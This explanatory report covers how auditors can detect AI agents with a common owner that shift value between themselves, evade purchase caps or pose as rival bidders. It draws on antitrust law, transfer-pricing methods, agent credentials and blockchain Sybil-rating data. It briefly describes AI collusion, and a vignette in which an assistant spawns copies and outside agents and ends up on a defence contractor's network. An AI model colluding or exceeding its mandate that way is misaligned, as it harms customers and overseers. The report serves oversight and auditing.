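# How auditors can detect self-dealing and coordination among AI agents that share an owner

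## What a shared owner changes, and what the auditor looks for

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as buying, selling or bidding, with little supervision. Most current agents run a large language model in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from an ordinary program that calls a language model. An agent's principal, also called its owner here, is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. The term "principal" comes from the common law of agency, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control (Kolt, 2025, *Governing AI Agents*).

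Other people meet an agent through an identity, the account or name it appears under, and one principal can hold many identities. In early 2026 security researchers got into the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 each. The site had no limit on registrations, so anyone with a short script could have added millions more. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, so the 1.5 million is only a count of accounts. Moltbook's users were mostly posting messages, but on a marketplace with the same ratio, a buyer comparing dozens of sellers might be dealing with a single owner.

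Agents with the same principal are sibling agents. Much of the existing vocabulary does not cover them. Reid and colleagues define a "counterparty agent" as one that a different principal operates, so two siblings in a sale are not counterparties in this sense. Reid and colleagues also exclude the case of a human principal who breaks the agreed rules, which an auditor of sibling agents has to deal with.

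### One owner at both ends of a sale

An observer can learn something from a price agreed between strangers, because the buyer wanted it lower, the seller wanted it higher, and either could have gone elsewhere. When the buyer and seller are agents with the same owner, neither bargains against the other, because the owner receives both sides' gains.

A hypothetical firm, Marlow, runs four agents on an online marketplace under four unconnected names. Agent A sells contract reviews to small businesses and buys the document processing it needs from agent B. Agents C and D both sell translation to the public, and both bid when a customer invites offers. An outside investor paid for A's development in return for a right to 40% of A's profit, but has no claim on B, C or D. The marketplace lets each owner buy at most 10,000 hours of computing time a month.

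Suppose A takes in $100,000 in a month after every cost except document processing, and B spends $20,000 doing the processing. If B charges $30,000, A makes $70,000 and B makes $10,000. If B charges $50,000, A makes $50,000 and B makes $30,000. If we ignore the investor for now, Marlow makes $80,000 either way. Marlow therefore has no reason to care what B charges, and an auditor can learn almost nothing from the price about what the work was worth.

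With the investor back in, Marlow cares a good deal:

| B's price | A's profit | Investor's 40% | Marlow's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $70,000 | $28,000 | $52,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $80,000 |

If A earns *R* before paying B, B's costs are *c*, the price is *p* and the investor's share of A's profit is *s*, then Marlow receives (1 − *s*)(*R* − *p*) + (*p* − *c*), which rearranges to (1 − *s*)*R* − *c* + *sp*. As long as A still makes a profit, each dollar added to the price gives Marlow another *s* dollars, here 40 cents, all of it from the investor. If the investor had a share of B's profit and none of A's, Marlow would have the opposite incentive and B would charge too little. It therefore helps to know who outside the firm has a stake in which agent before looking at any price, because that indicates whether to expect the price to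 be too high or too low.

### Who can lose

The investor's loss is an example of value shifting, which means moving profit or resources between siblings on terms that strangers would not accept. Price is the obvious way to shift value, but free data, an interest-free loan or a bill that never falls due would also work. The loss falls on whoever has a claim on one agent but not the other. That could be an investor, a lender, a business partner on a profit share, or a tax authority where the two agents' profits are taxed under different rules. If no one has such a claim, the odd price only affects the owner's bookkeeping. To measure the loss, the auditor needs to know the price independent parties would have agreed on in the same circumstances, which tax law calls the arm's-length price.

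A shared owner can also get around the cap on computing time. Suppose each of Marlow's four agents buys 4,000 hours. Every account is well under the 10,000-hour cap and no single purchase looks unusual, but Marlow has bought 16,000 hours. Even if the prices are ordinary, this harms the marketplace and the other buyers it rationed the hours to protect. Auditors can detect the breach only through aggregation, which means adding up the activity of all the sibling agents before applying the limit. Owners can use the same method to get around limits on free trials, purchases and votes.

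A shared owner can also mislead the customers of C and D. Suppose a publisher wants a manual translated and gets three bids, from C, D and an unrelated seller. It believes three sellers are competing for the job, but there are only two, because Marlow owns both C and D. Marlow can have D bid absurdly high so that C's high bid looks reasonable. The publisher's mistake about who is competing harms it more than the prices themselves. If both bids had been labelled "a Marlow service", the publisher could have looked for another bidder.

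### Why "collusion" fits awkwardly

AI safety researchers would probably call all of this collusion, and the term partly fits. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. It contrasts this with the classic idea of collusion, in which two or more parties secretly cooperate at someone else's expense, usually in breach of a law, rule or ethical standard. The paper's definition doesn't require intent, which is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm. It also covers agents whose interests already coincide, whereas classic collusion is between rivals who have a reason to compete but find a way not to.

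Siblings can collude under this definition, but the word "unwanted" is hard for an auditor to apply. Marlow wants C and D to cooperate, and the publisher would rather they didn't. The publisher's preference alone doesn't make the cooperation wrong, because customers would also rather that two salespeople from the same shop undercut each other, and nobody thinks the shop owes them that. Hammond and colleagues were mapping risks, for which a broad definition is sensible. An auditor making a finding against a particular owner needs to name the rule that made the cooperation wrong.

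Narrower definitions of collusion specify that a rule must be broken, but they are hard to apply to agents that share an owner. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes collusion as a coordinated departure from prescribed rules by multiple actors who gain at others' expense. It is doubtful that Marlow's agents count as multiple actors in the relevant sense. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) discusses an older definition with three parts (secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at a victim's expense), under which at least two of the colluding agents must benefit. In the sale of document processing, B benefits but A is worse off on its own books. The same paper adds that the agents must communicate, explicitly or implicitly, since otherwise they are only coordinating.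 But Marlow could write each agent's share of the computing hours into its instructions in advance, and the four would break the cap without communicating with each other. These definitions suit agents that are at least nominally rivals, like those in the pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026).

American antitrust law faced the same difficulty with companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and a conspiracy requires at least two parties. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary count as two. Copperweld had bought Regal, a steel tubing maker that its previous owner ran as an unincorporated division, and turned it into a subsidiary. When a former Regal manager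 founded a competing firm, a warning letter from Copperweld led a supplier to back out of building the firm's tubing mill, which delayed the firm by nine months. A jury found that Copperweld and Regal had conspired and awarded about $2.5 million in damages, which was then tripled under antitrust law.

The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to three. It held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest", like a team of horses under one driver. An agreement between them doesn't combine economic power that previously served different goals, because the parent can take full control at any time. The majority also noted that Regal had been no greater a threat to competition as a subsidiary than as a division, and saw no sense in making liability depend on legal form.

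The Court was writing about companies, but its reasoning needs only a short extension to cover software agents. The Court also treated the officers and employees of a single firm as incapable of conspiring with one another, and an agent running on Marlow's account is surely no more separate from Marlow than an employee is. On that reasoning, C and D could fix their prices together every morning without violating Section 1.

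The majority admitted that this leaves a gap, because one firm may do what two firms may not, even when the economic effect is the same. It left such conduct to monopolisation law and the review of acquisitions. Justice Stevens, dissenting, would have kept affiliates liable for conspiring with each other and asked in each case whether competition had suffered. But he too thought it safe to assume that affiliates do not compete vigorously, so that price-fixing between them removes no competition that would otherwise exist. His main objection was to excusing the two companies for keeping a newcomer out. So neither side thought customers were entitled to competition between affiliates. The Court had leaned towards such an entitlement in 1951, when it held two subsidiaries of a liquor distiller liable for jointly refusing to supply a wholesaler and said that the rule applied especially to affiliates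 that "hold themselves out as competitors". *Copperweld* overruled the earlier decisions so far as they conflicted with it.

*Copperweld* expressly left open whether the one-actor rule covers partly owned companies. In 2010, in *American Needle v. National Football League*, the Court refused to treat the league's separately owned teams as one actor when they licensed their trademarks jointly. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2010), the teams lacked both the unified decision-making and the single pool of economic power that *Copperweld* had relied on. Another firm, Reed Smith (2010), thought the language about independent centres of decision-making could weaken the protection of subsidiaries with a minority owner. Marlow's investor has a share of A's profit but apparently no say in running it, so A probably still counts as part of the same actor as Marlow. If D turned out to belong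 to somebody else, its price agreement with C would be an ordinary cartel.

An agreement between true siblings is not wrong in itself, so any wrong must lie elsewhere. In Marlow's case, it would be a breach of the computing cap, a breach of whatever Marlow promised the investor about A's profit, or a false claim of independence made to the publisher.

A German bus tender shows that bidders with a shared owner can be denied a contract for failing to bid independently, even where cartel law does not apply. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When EU public procurement and antitrust rules meet* describes the case. A trader, called J in the court papers, and a bus company of which J was sole shareholder and managing director each bid for local services in a Bavarian district. J submitted both bids, and the district rejected both. EU cartel law, like American law, does not cover arrangements within a single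 economic unit. But the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2022 that the duty to treat bidders equally can bar an award to such a pair if their bids are "neither autonomous nor independent". The authority need only show that the link between the bidders influenced the content of their bids, not what the coordination was for or what it achieved.

Some buyers ask bidders to certify in writing that they have not consulted their competitors. Idowu and colleagues describe how these certificates make prosecution easier, because a false statement is itself an offence. Marlow might answer that D is not C's competitor, so a certificate meant to catch coordination between agents that share an owner should explicitly mention affiliates.

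### Siblings that break no rule

The ruling on the bus tender allows related firms to bid against each other if they prepare their bids separately, and it requires the authority to look at the facts before excluding anyone. The majority in *Copperweld* also saw legitimate reasons for separate subsidiaries, which may improve management or avoid tax complications. An owner of agents may have similar reasons for keeping them separate, such as wanting one brand for law offices and another for students, accounts with separate budgets, or separate credentials so that a thief who steals one password does not get access to everything.

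Even trading with oneself can be lawful. *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014), from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, defines a "self-trade" as one in which two orders from the same firm unintentionally match and the security's ultimate owner stays the same. FINRA generally accepts such trades as genuine if they come from unrelated algorithms or distinct strategies. Under FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, brokers must have procedures to prevent a pattern of self-trades from a single algorithm or from related ones. Algorithms inside the smallest separately controlled unit of a firm count as related unless there is reason to think otherwise. In a release on the rule, the SEC, the US securities regulator, noted that trades without a change of owner are outright violations when their purpose is fraudulent or manipulative.

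The distinction also applies to AI agents that share an owner, but I would not rely too heavily on the analogy, because a broker's algorithms run inside a firm that regulators already inspect.

If two of Marlow's agents run on separate instructions, share no memory and cannot see each other's prices, they may well deal with each other much as strangers would. Common ownership gives Marlow the means, and sometimes the motive, to coordinate them, but it does not prove that Marlow did.

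### The order of the audit

The auditor first links agents to their owner, because the later steps depend on it. Until the auditor knows that Marlow owns all four agents, B looks like an ordinary supplier to A, the computing purchases seem to come from four small customers, and C and D look like rivals.

After establishing that agents share an owner, the auditor checks whether these siblings deal with each other on terms that strangers would have accepted. This is hardest when they sell data, a model or know-how for which no comparable sale exists. The auditor then adds up the siblings' activity, applies each limit to the total, and examines the prices and bids that siblings such as C and D offer to outsiders. The auditor can do all of this from transaction records, without inspecting any agent's internals.

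The auditor examines the agents themselves later, because this requires access that an owner may resist giving. The auditor needs the agents' instructions, the messages between them, and copies of the agents to rerun under changed conditions. Finally, the auditor decides whether the evidence proves that Marlow exceeded a limit, breached a duty or contradicted a claim of independence, or only that its agents' behaviour calls for an explanation.

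## Finding out which agents have the same owner

The best evidence that two agents have the same owner is a record in which a verified person or company accepts responsibility for both, made before anyone had a reason to dispute it. Many businesses already hold similar records. A marketplace has to pay its sellers, and if it pays Marlow's agents C and D through the same bank account, the auditor has nearly established that they share an owner. Card companies also hold such records. Reid and colleagues describe Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets some Australian cardholders authorise an AI agent to buy things for them. The merchant and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase, and the bank that issued the card knows whose agent it was.

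An owner's declaration is much weaker evidence, because Marlow could enter a different name on each of four registration forms. Several proposals would therefore attach a verified identity to each agent.

### Credentials that name the owner

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that every agent in a market should have a public cryptographic key listed in a central directory. The agent signs its messages with the matching private key, and anyone can check the signature against the public key. The market would admit only agents whose keys were tied to their owner's verified legal identity. An auditor could then find an owner's agents by searching the directory for that owner.

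The rule would extend to agents that other agents create. Agents often start helpers, and a helper with its own key would otherwise appear to be a new, unrelated agent. If C starts a helper to bid on its behalf, Marlow would count as the owner of the helper and of any agents the helper starts. Tomašev and colleagues also mention agents that several agents create together, but they do not say whom the directory should list as the owner if the creators belong to different firms.

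Reid and colleagues would add a limit of "at most one root credential per human principal". Each agent would also be visibly bound to its principal, so a rating system could discount forty endorsements all from one person's agents. They suggest this as a control but make no policy recommendations. They concede that the obvious ways of checking for duplicates, such as state documents, phone numbers and credit cards, are hard to scale.

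A limit per person does little to constrain a company with staff. Marlow could have one employee register C and another register D, each with a genuine credential. The directory would have to record whom each employee was acting for, and the auditor would have to check that against payroll or company records. An owner could also pay strangers to register agents in their own names.

Sometimes nobody is hiding anything and the link is lost anyway. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this happens inside an organisation:

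- The agent runs on a service account that several people share, or that belongs to nobody.
- The agent serves several principals, and the logs do not show which one it was serving on a given task.
- The organisation never connected the agent's ID to an accountable person.

They think existing technology can fix all three. They would give each running copy of an agent an ID, so that an investigator can tell otherwise identical copies apart. Where several companies share a market, each would sign the log of what its own agents did. The signature commits the company to its account, but the account could still be false.

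The larger problem is that many agents have no ID. A commercial platform can issue IDs to its own agents, but someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no such issuer, and nobody has the authority to impose one on the open internet. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where a free service called Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal. No equivalent service exists for agents. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw without a central provider. Current decentralised systems make them expire quickly instead, which works badly for long-running agents. For now, a missing credential is poor evidence of concealment, because many honest agents don't have one.

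### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two easily confused problems. "Thin" identity ties an AI's action to a human principal. "Thick" identity sorts AI systems into distinct, lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the agents themselves.

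Their opening example shows why both are hard. A user lets an assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

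An auditor looking for agents that share an owner mostly needs to know who owns each one. For example, Marlow owns agent C whether or not C is the same agent it was last month.

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves when they formed it, and a change of owner would take effect only once publicly recorded. The AI managing the A-corp would hold a master key and could issue narrower permissions, called tokens, to other AI systems. One token might allow purchases up to $100, while another might allow an AI only to read network settings. Any action signed with the key or a token would legally be the A-corp's. An investigator could start from a disputed purchase and follow the tokens back to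 the master key, the A-corp and its owners, without having to determine how many AIs took part.

This works well for helpers, which could do nothing on the A-corp's behalf without a token, but less well for siblings, because one person could own several A-corps. Arbel and colleagues doubt that AIs will create a new A-corp for every copy of themselves, since registration and capital cost money, and AT&T has not set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. That is a fair argument against millions of A-corps, but Marlow would need only two, which could pose as rival translators or get round the computing cap. The registry therefore helps the auditor only if the auditor can search it by owner.

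### Privacy and the cost of registering

A public list of agents and their owners would make that search easy for everyone, including Marlow's competitors, who could see what Marlow was buying. If a person's agent asked around about a medical condition or a divorce, others could trace the questions to that person by name.

Arbel and colleagues suggest a compromise modeled on credit cards. A merchant learns that a card is valid, but the bank reveals who holds it only when legal process requires it. Likewise, a business dealing with an A-corp would see a valid credential, and investigators could obtain the owner's name if they needed it.

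This works when the victim knows something has gone wrong. The publisher with bids from C and D would see two valid credentials and have no reason to complain. A registry could help by telling the publisher whether two bidders in the same tender have the same owner. The publisher would learn that it had two competing bidders instead of three, but not who owned them. The registry would have to restrict these queries to people involved in a real transaction, because anyone who could ask about every pair of agents could work out which agents share an owner across the whole registry.

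Registration also has to be compulsory to be much use here, because the owners an auditor most wants to find are the least likely to volunteer. Arbel and colleagues give other reasons voluntary registration would fall short: accident victims never chose to deal with the agent that hurt them, some businesses prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not know. They want the law eventually to require registration for agents that act in public, and to require businesses to check it. They also propose a lighter version for high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare.

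Checking a credential would take milliseconds, but verifying the human behind it is expensive, and that cost would burden small operators most. Verification seems most justified where a rule depends on the number of owners, as in a purchase cap or a tender. It is much harder to justify for an agent that only reads web pages.

### Following the money

When agents have no credentials, an auditor can look at who paid for their accounts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that anyone can write to for a fee. The standard went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. The researchers collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, up to 13 May, for a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000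 ratings.

The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it checks only the address that submits the rating. An owner can open a new wallet, send it a little money for fees and submit the rating from there. The typical fee was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two. But the public ledger records the payment that funds the new wallet. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to the one that first funded that wallet, and so on back to a root. They flagged reviewers who shared a root as a possible "Sybil" group, the security term for one party posing as many. They then recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviews.

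| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of those left with no rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Removing the flagged reviews left most agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no ratings. Among agents that still had ratings, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base.

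The Ethereum figures look like promotion. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of the rated agents that had a valid listing and offered a service, which are the agents a customer might hire. On Base they had rated nearly all the rated agents, including 98.5% of those with a blank listing, which an owner would have little apparent reason to promote. The funding trail links reviewers to each other, but does not by itself link them to the owner of the agent they praised. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry make that link by extending the ban on self-review to every wallet in the owner's funding group, and that it cap each group's influence.

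Wallets with the same first funder can also have different owners. A cryptocurrency exchange typically pays out withdrawals from a few of its own wallets, so thousands of strangers may have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues left out wallets first funded by smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, but they describe no similar step for exchanges and give no false-positive rate. In a large market, even a small error rate would produce many false matches. The flagged percentages are therefore better read as the share of reviewers who need further checking than as the share who were fake.

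Matching transaction histories can be convincing evidence that wallets share an owner. In one group on Base, a single operator had funded 80 wallets through the same smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. The entire history of 56 wallets was eight transactions followed by ten ratings in a row. Eighty unrelated customers would not behave like this. The main test had excluded these wallets because their money came through a contract, and the researchers found them only by tracing the contract's operator separately. Excluding contracts avoids some false matches but misses groups like this one.

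Other trails end at an intermediary. An account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities at registration and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. An auditor who assumed the first holder was the owner would have counted all 6,975 agents as having the same owner. Payments for work can also fail to identify an owner. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited a traceable payment, 668 led to the same escrow account, which holds the money for every job on that service. If an owner funds each wallet from a different source, tracing the funds may not reveal a common origin.

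### Shared machinery and timing

Agents with the same owner often run on the same servers, use the same software and start work at the same moment, but so do many agents with different owners. In the ERC-8004 data, 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, have descriptions based on the same template for an AI-driven trading agent. Yet ownership on that blockchain looks unusually even, with the top 1% of wallets holding 12.1% of the agents, compared with 58.5% on Ethereum. The shared text could mean that one owner spread its agents over a huge number of wallets, or that a huge number of people used the same tool to make an agent.

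A shared feature is stronger evidence of common ownership when it is rare among agents with different owners. Using the same popular model and renting space from the same cloud company is very weak evidence, because many unrelated agents do both. A shared private server, unpublished set of instructions or recovery phone number is much stronger evidence.

Timing can also suggest that agents share an owner. On Ethereum, just 446 transactions registered 15,607 agents, nearly half the total. The same party handled all the agents registered in a single transaction, though that party may have been a platform. Agents that all change their prices within a second of a news report may only be reacting to the same news. If agent D goes quiet whenever agent C's server is down for maintenance, that is unlikely to be a coincidence. Bids that move together can also point to a common owner, once the auditor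 has allowed for costs and demand.

Reid and colleagues include this kind of statistical detection among their controls, and note that online marketplaces already use it against fake accounts and reviews. They class it as a way to recover after prevention has failed. That seems right, because an owner who knows which patterns the auditor looks for can easily vary the agents' servers, wording and timing.

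### How financial auditors look for undeclared relationships

Auditors of company accounts face an older version of this problem, such as when a director secretly owns one of the company's suppliers. International Standard on Auditing 550 (ISA 550) and AS 2410 set out what they must do. AS 2410 comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

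Under both standards, the auditor asks management for a list of related parties and then tests whether the list is complete. ISA 550 requires the auditor to inspect confirmations from banks and lawyers and the minutes of shareholder and board meetings, and to stay alert for other signs of related parties in the company's records. When a significant transaction is outside the normal course of business, the auditor must ask what it was for and whether a related party could be involved. Under AS 2410, an auditor who finds signs of an undisclosed related party must do more than ask management about it. If the suspicion proves correct, the auditor must also find out why the company left the party out and consider what else it may have left out.

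The same approach would work on Marlow. The auditor would ask for a list of every agent and account, then compare it with Marlow's cloud bills, bank payments and records of who holds which keys. If the list names only A and B but the cloud bill covers four agents, the auditor has found two more agents with the same owner and has reason to doubt the rest of the list.

Both standards also cover companies that state in their accounts that a related-party deal was on arm's-length terms. The auditor must obtain evidence for this claim. Under AS 2410, if the evidence is insufficient and management will not change the statement, the auditor must issue a qualified or adverse opinion, even if the statement begins with "management believes". The guidance to ISA 550 adds that price is often easier to compare than other terms, such as the time allowed for payment. So if Marlow claims that B charges A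 the market rate, it should have to produce the comparison.

These methods depend on what information the auditor can get. A company's auditor can ask for board minutes and write to its bank, whereas a marketplace investigating one of its sellers may have only its own records and what its terms of service let it demand. Even an auditor with full access may miss some relationships, because management itself may not know of them all, as ISA 550 acknowledges.

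### When control is only partial

So far Marlow has owned its agents outright. Suppose a separate firm runs D, and Marlow owns 30% of that firm and is its largest customer. Whether C and D are siblings depends on the test of control.

Accounting rules define related parties fairly broadly. Where a country's own rules on them are minimal, ISA 550 treats parties as related if one has control or "significant influence" over the other, or if they have common controlling owners, owners who are close family, or the same key managers. International accounting standards presume that anyone with at least 20% of the votes has significant influence, unless the facts clearly show otherwise. The US regulations on pricing within corporate groups set no percentage. They count any kind of control, whether or not it is legally enforceable, and the test is "the reality of the control".

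*Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) describes deals in which technology giants invest in AI startups that then become significant customers for their key products and services. According to tax specialists, this growing interdependence could lead revenue agencies to consider whether the two sides are related for tax purposes.

An investor that also supplies computing power a startup cannot do without may be able to dictate terms, however small its stake. But a startup can depend heavily on one supplier without being controlled by it. It can still bargain hard, especially if other shareholders would lose from a bad price.

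With agents, shareholdings may be the wrong place to start. Marlow could own no part of the firm that runs D and still write D's pricing instructions under a service contract, while Marlow's investor takes 40% of A's profit and apparently controls nothing. The auditor should ask separately who can change an agent's instructions, who holds its keys, who can switch it off and who keeps the profit. Which answer matters depends on the rule. The computing cap applies to whoever ends up using the hours, whereas in a tender the auditor needs to know who can influence the bid, which was also the deciding question in the German bus case.

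The US regulations presume control when two parties have arbitrarily shifted income between them. A tax authority can use that presumption to make a company explain itself, but an auditor of agents should treat it with care. An auditor who infers a common owner from a strange price, and then condemns the price because the owner is the same, has counted the same evidence twice. At least some of the evidence for common ownership must come from something other than the price.

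## Testing a transaction against the price strangers would pay

Once the auditor knows that Marlow owns both A and B, the auditor needs to check the price one charged the other, because nobody had to bargain over it. Tax authorities have the same problem with multinational companies. A subsidiary in a high-tax country can overpay a sister company in a low-tax one, so that more of the group's profit is taxed at the lower rate. The OECD (2022), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, explains how to test such prices in its *Transfer Pricing Guidelines*. A separate OECD recommendation calls on governments to follow the guidelines.

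The test applies the arm's-length principle, which comes from Article 9 of the OECD's model tax treaty. If two related companies deal on terms that independent companies would not have agreed, and one of them earns less as a result, a tax authority may tax that company as if it had earned the missing profit. The principle covers payment dates, guarantees and other terms as well as prices. An auditor applying it to Marlow would estimate how much profit A would have made if B had belonged to somebody else.

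The OECD accepts that minority shareholders can bring prices closer to arm's length, but only if they have influence over pricing and use it. Marlow's investor has a 40% share but apparently no influence over pricing, so auditors can't assume that its share keeps the price at arm's length.

Some critics consider the principle flawed because related businesses save money by working together and there is no accepted rule for dividing the saving. The main alternative is to divide the group's combined profit by a fixed formula, based on factors such as payroll, assets and sales. The OECD rejects this, partly because countries would have to agree on one formula. A marketplace could avoid that problem by imposing a formula on its sellers, but a formula can also assign a profit to a business that would have lost money on its own. This matters here because the investor paid for a share of A's profit,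 not a share of an average across Marlow's agents.

The OECD may soon change its guidelines on services sold within a group, the kind B sells to A. It opened a consultation on a new version of that chapter in June 2026. According to EY's *OECD releases Public Consultation Document on Transfer Pricing Guidelines revision*, the draft keeps the general principles and adds many worked examples. The OECD aims to finalize the new guidance by 2027 (Bloomberg Tax, *OECD Aims to Finalize New Intragroup Services Guidance by 2027*, 2026).

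### What A actually bought

The auditor starts with the contract, if there is one, and compares it with what the two agents did. Agents that share an owner can ignore terms that strangers would usually hold each other to. Where the contract and the conduct differ materially, the OECD relies on the conduct. In one of its examples, a parent company licenses intellectual property to a subsidiary in return for a royalty, but the parent also negotiates with the customers, supplies staff and technical support, and controls the business risk. The OECD concludes that the parent is running the business itself, so the auditor should not price the arrangement as a licence.

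Some transfers never appear on an invoice. In another OECD example, a parent company pays an outside firm for services that its subsidiaries receive, and never charges them. Marlow could do the same by having A pay for software that only B uses.

The auditor then asks what work each agent did. If the unrelated sellers of document processing check their output for errors but B leaves the checking to A, B provides less service than they do and should charge less.

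Risk also affects the price. A seller that promises to redo faulty batches for free can reasonably charge more, but the OECD requires more than the promise. The party taking the risk must be able to decide whether to accept it and how to respond to it, and must actually make those decisions. It must also have access to enough money to cover the loss. If B promises to cover A's losses up to 5,000 credits but has only 50 credits and no way to get more, A should not pay extra for the promise. B also cannot claim a reward for a risk it accepted after the outcome was known.

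The part about decisions is awkward to apply to agents, because one Marlow employee may decide for both A and B. The auditor can at least check who paid when a batch went wrong.

### Choosing comparables

A comparable is a transaction between independent parties that is similar enough to serve as a benchmark. The OECD judges similarity by the contract terms, the work and risks each side takes on, the product or service, the market conditions and the business strategies. A difference matters only if it could materially affect the price or margin being compared. The auditor must then adjust for it or, if no reasonably accurate adjustment is possible, look for a better comparable.

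B's own sales to outsiders are a good place to start, because the same accounts cover those sales and B's sales to A. But the comparison can mislead if the quantities differ. In an OECD example, a company sells 1,000 tons of a product to an affiliate at $80 a ton and 500 tons to a stranger at $100. The affiliate pays 20% less per ton but buys twice as much, so the auditor has to find out what volume discount sellers of similar products usually give. If B sells only to A, the auditor has to use other sellers' prices.

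The choice of comparables can decide the result, so the auditor should settle the criteria before seeing which prices meet them. The OECD allows an auditor to drop an extreme result if it reveals a difference the auditor had overlooked, but not merely because it is far from the others. The auditor still has to use judgement. The tax news site RegFollower describes guidance from the UK tax authority in which a list might be narrowed from 16 companies doing computing research to the three that do only software research. Those three may well be more comparable, but an auditor who already knows their results could find a respectable reason for choosing them.

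Marlow also needs a chance to challenge the comparables. Tax authorities hold confidential records about other taxpayers, and the OECD considers it unfair to use those records against a company that cannot see them. A marketplace that relies on its other sellers' private prices has the same problem. It could show Marlow the prices and terms without the sellers' names, although in a small market Marlow might guess who the sellers are.

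### The five methods

The OECD describes five ways to estimate an arm's-length result. It does not require more than one, but an auditor can weigh the results of several in difficult cases. Suppose, for example, that B spends 7.5 credits processing each batch of documents and another 0.5 on general overheads.

The **comparable uncontrolled price** method compares B's price directly with the price strangers charge each other. The OECD prefers it whenever it is as reliable as the alternatives. The products must match very closely, because a small difference between them can change the price a lot. Sales of Colombian coffee beans between strangers are a good benchmark for sales of similar Colombian beans between affiliates. If the only available benchmark is for Brazilian beans, the auditor has to find out whether one sells for more than the other. Similarly, the price for processing typed pages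 could be a bad guide to the price for processing handwritten ones.

**Resale price.** The auditor starts with the price at which the buyer resells to an outsider and subtracts the gross margin that independent resellers earn. If A resold B's batches unchanged for 12 credits, and independent resellers earned a 25% margin, the arm's-length price would be 12 × 0.75 = 9 credits. The products can differ more than under the first method, because selling toasters takes much the same work as selling blenders. The resellers' duties matter more, because a reseller that pays for warranty repairs needs a larger margin than one that doesn't. The method becomes unreliable when the buyer transforms what it bought. A turns the processed documents into contract reviews, so its customers are also paying for A's work.

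**Cost plus** adds an ordinary mark-up to the seller's costs. If independent processors add 20% to their processing costs, B's price should be 7.5 × 1.2 = 9 credits. The method suits many services, but both sides of the comparison must count the same costs. If the independent processors include overheads and B does not, the auditor must correct for this before comparing their mark-ups. Sometimes cost has little to do with price, as when cheap research leads to a valuable discovery. An owner can also shift costs between its agents. If A pays for B's servers, B's recorded costs are too low, and so is the mark-up calculated from them.

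The **transactional net margin method** compares a party's profit after operating expenses, as a percentage of costs, sales or assets, with that of independent companies. At a price of 14 credits, B would make 6 credits on total costs of 8, or 75%. If independent processors made 12.5%, the arm's-length price would again be 9. The auditor usually tests whichever party does the simpler work and needs full financial data only for that party. Net margins are less sensitive than prices to differences between products, which helps when only whole companies' accounts are available.

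But net profit also depends on competition, management, spare capacity and how new the business is. The OECD reports that many countries worry that people use this method without adjusting for these differences. The method can also miss a bad price. If B wasted so much that each batch cost it 12.5 credits, a price of 14 would give it an ordinary-looking 12% profit. A would still be paying far more than the 9 credits strangers charged, and an independent buyer would have gone elsewhere.

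The last method, **profit split**, combines both parties' profit from the transaction and divides it according to their contributions. It suits cases where both contribute something valuable that has no close equivalent, where their work is too intertwined to value separately, or where they share the main risks. One version first pays each party an ordinary return for its routine work. If A and B made 3,000 credits together and routine work accounted for 1,000, the auditor would divide only the remaining 2,000. If A had spent three times as much as B on the development that produced this remaining profit, A might get 1,500 and B 500.

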